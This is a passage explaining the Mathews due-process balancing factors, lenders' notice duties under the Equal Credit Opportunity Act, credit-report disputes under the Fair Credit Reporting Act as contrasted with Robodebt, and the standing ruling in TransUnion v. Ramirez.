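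*Mathews* also set out what courts should weigh when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake, and how far another safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard.

This is close to the calculation for the agency's reviews. The agency makes 670 reviews to spare 392 truthful people, or about 1.7 reviews for each person spared. If we ignore the nine liars it lets go, the reviews are worthwhile when a wrongful penalty does more harm than the cost of those 1.7 reviews. A court rarely has such exact figures, since an agency may not know its own error rate. Due process generally binds governments and not private lenders.

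The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B generally require lenders to tell an applicant their decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If they refuse, they must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. One reason on the regulation's sample form is "Unable to verify income". An applicant given that reason could send better proof, but the rule doesn't require the lender to reconsider.

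If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant see the report for free and dispute it. The credit bureau must usually investigate within 30 days and correct or delete anything it can't verify. The bureau therefore has to support a disputed entry, whereas under Robodebt people had to disprove debts the government had inferred.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act also provides for damages, but a person generally has to show that the company broke one of the Act's rules, for example by failing to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau TransUnion had flagged people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their first and last names matched a government list. The Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the class action could sue over the false flags in federal court, because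 TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but the Court held that they had not suffered a concrete harm.
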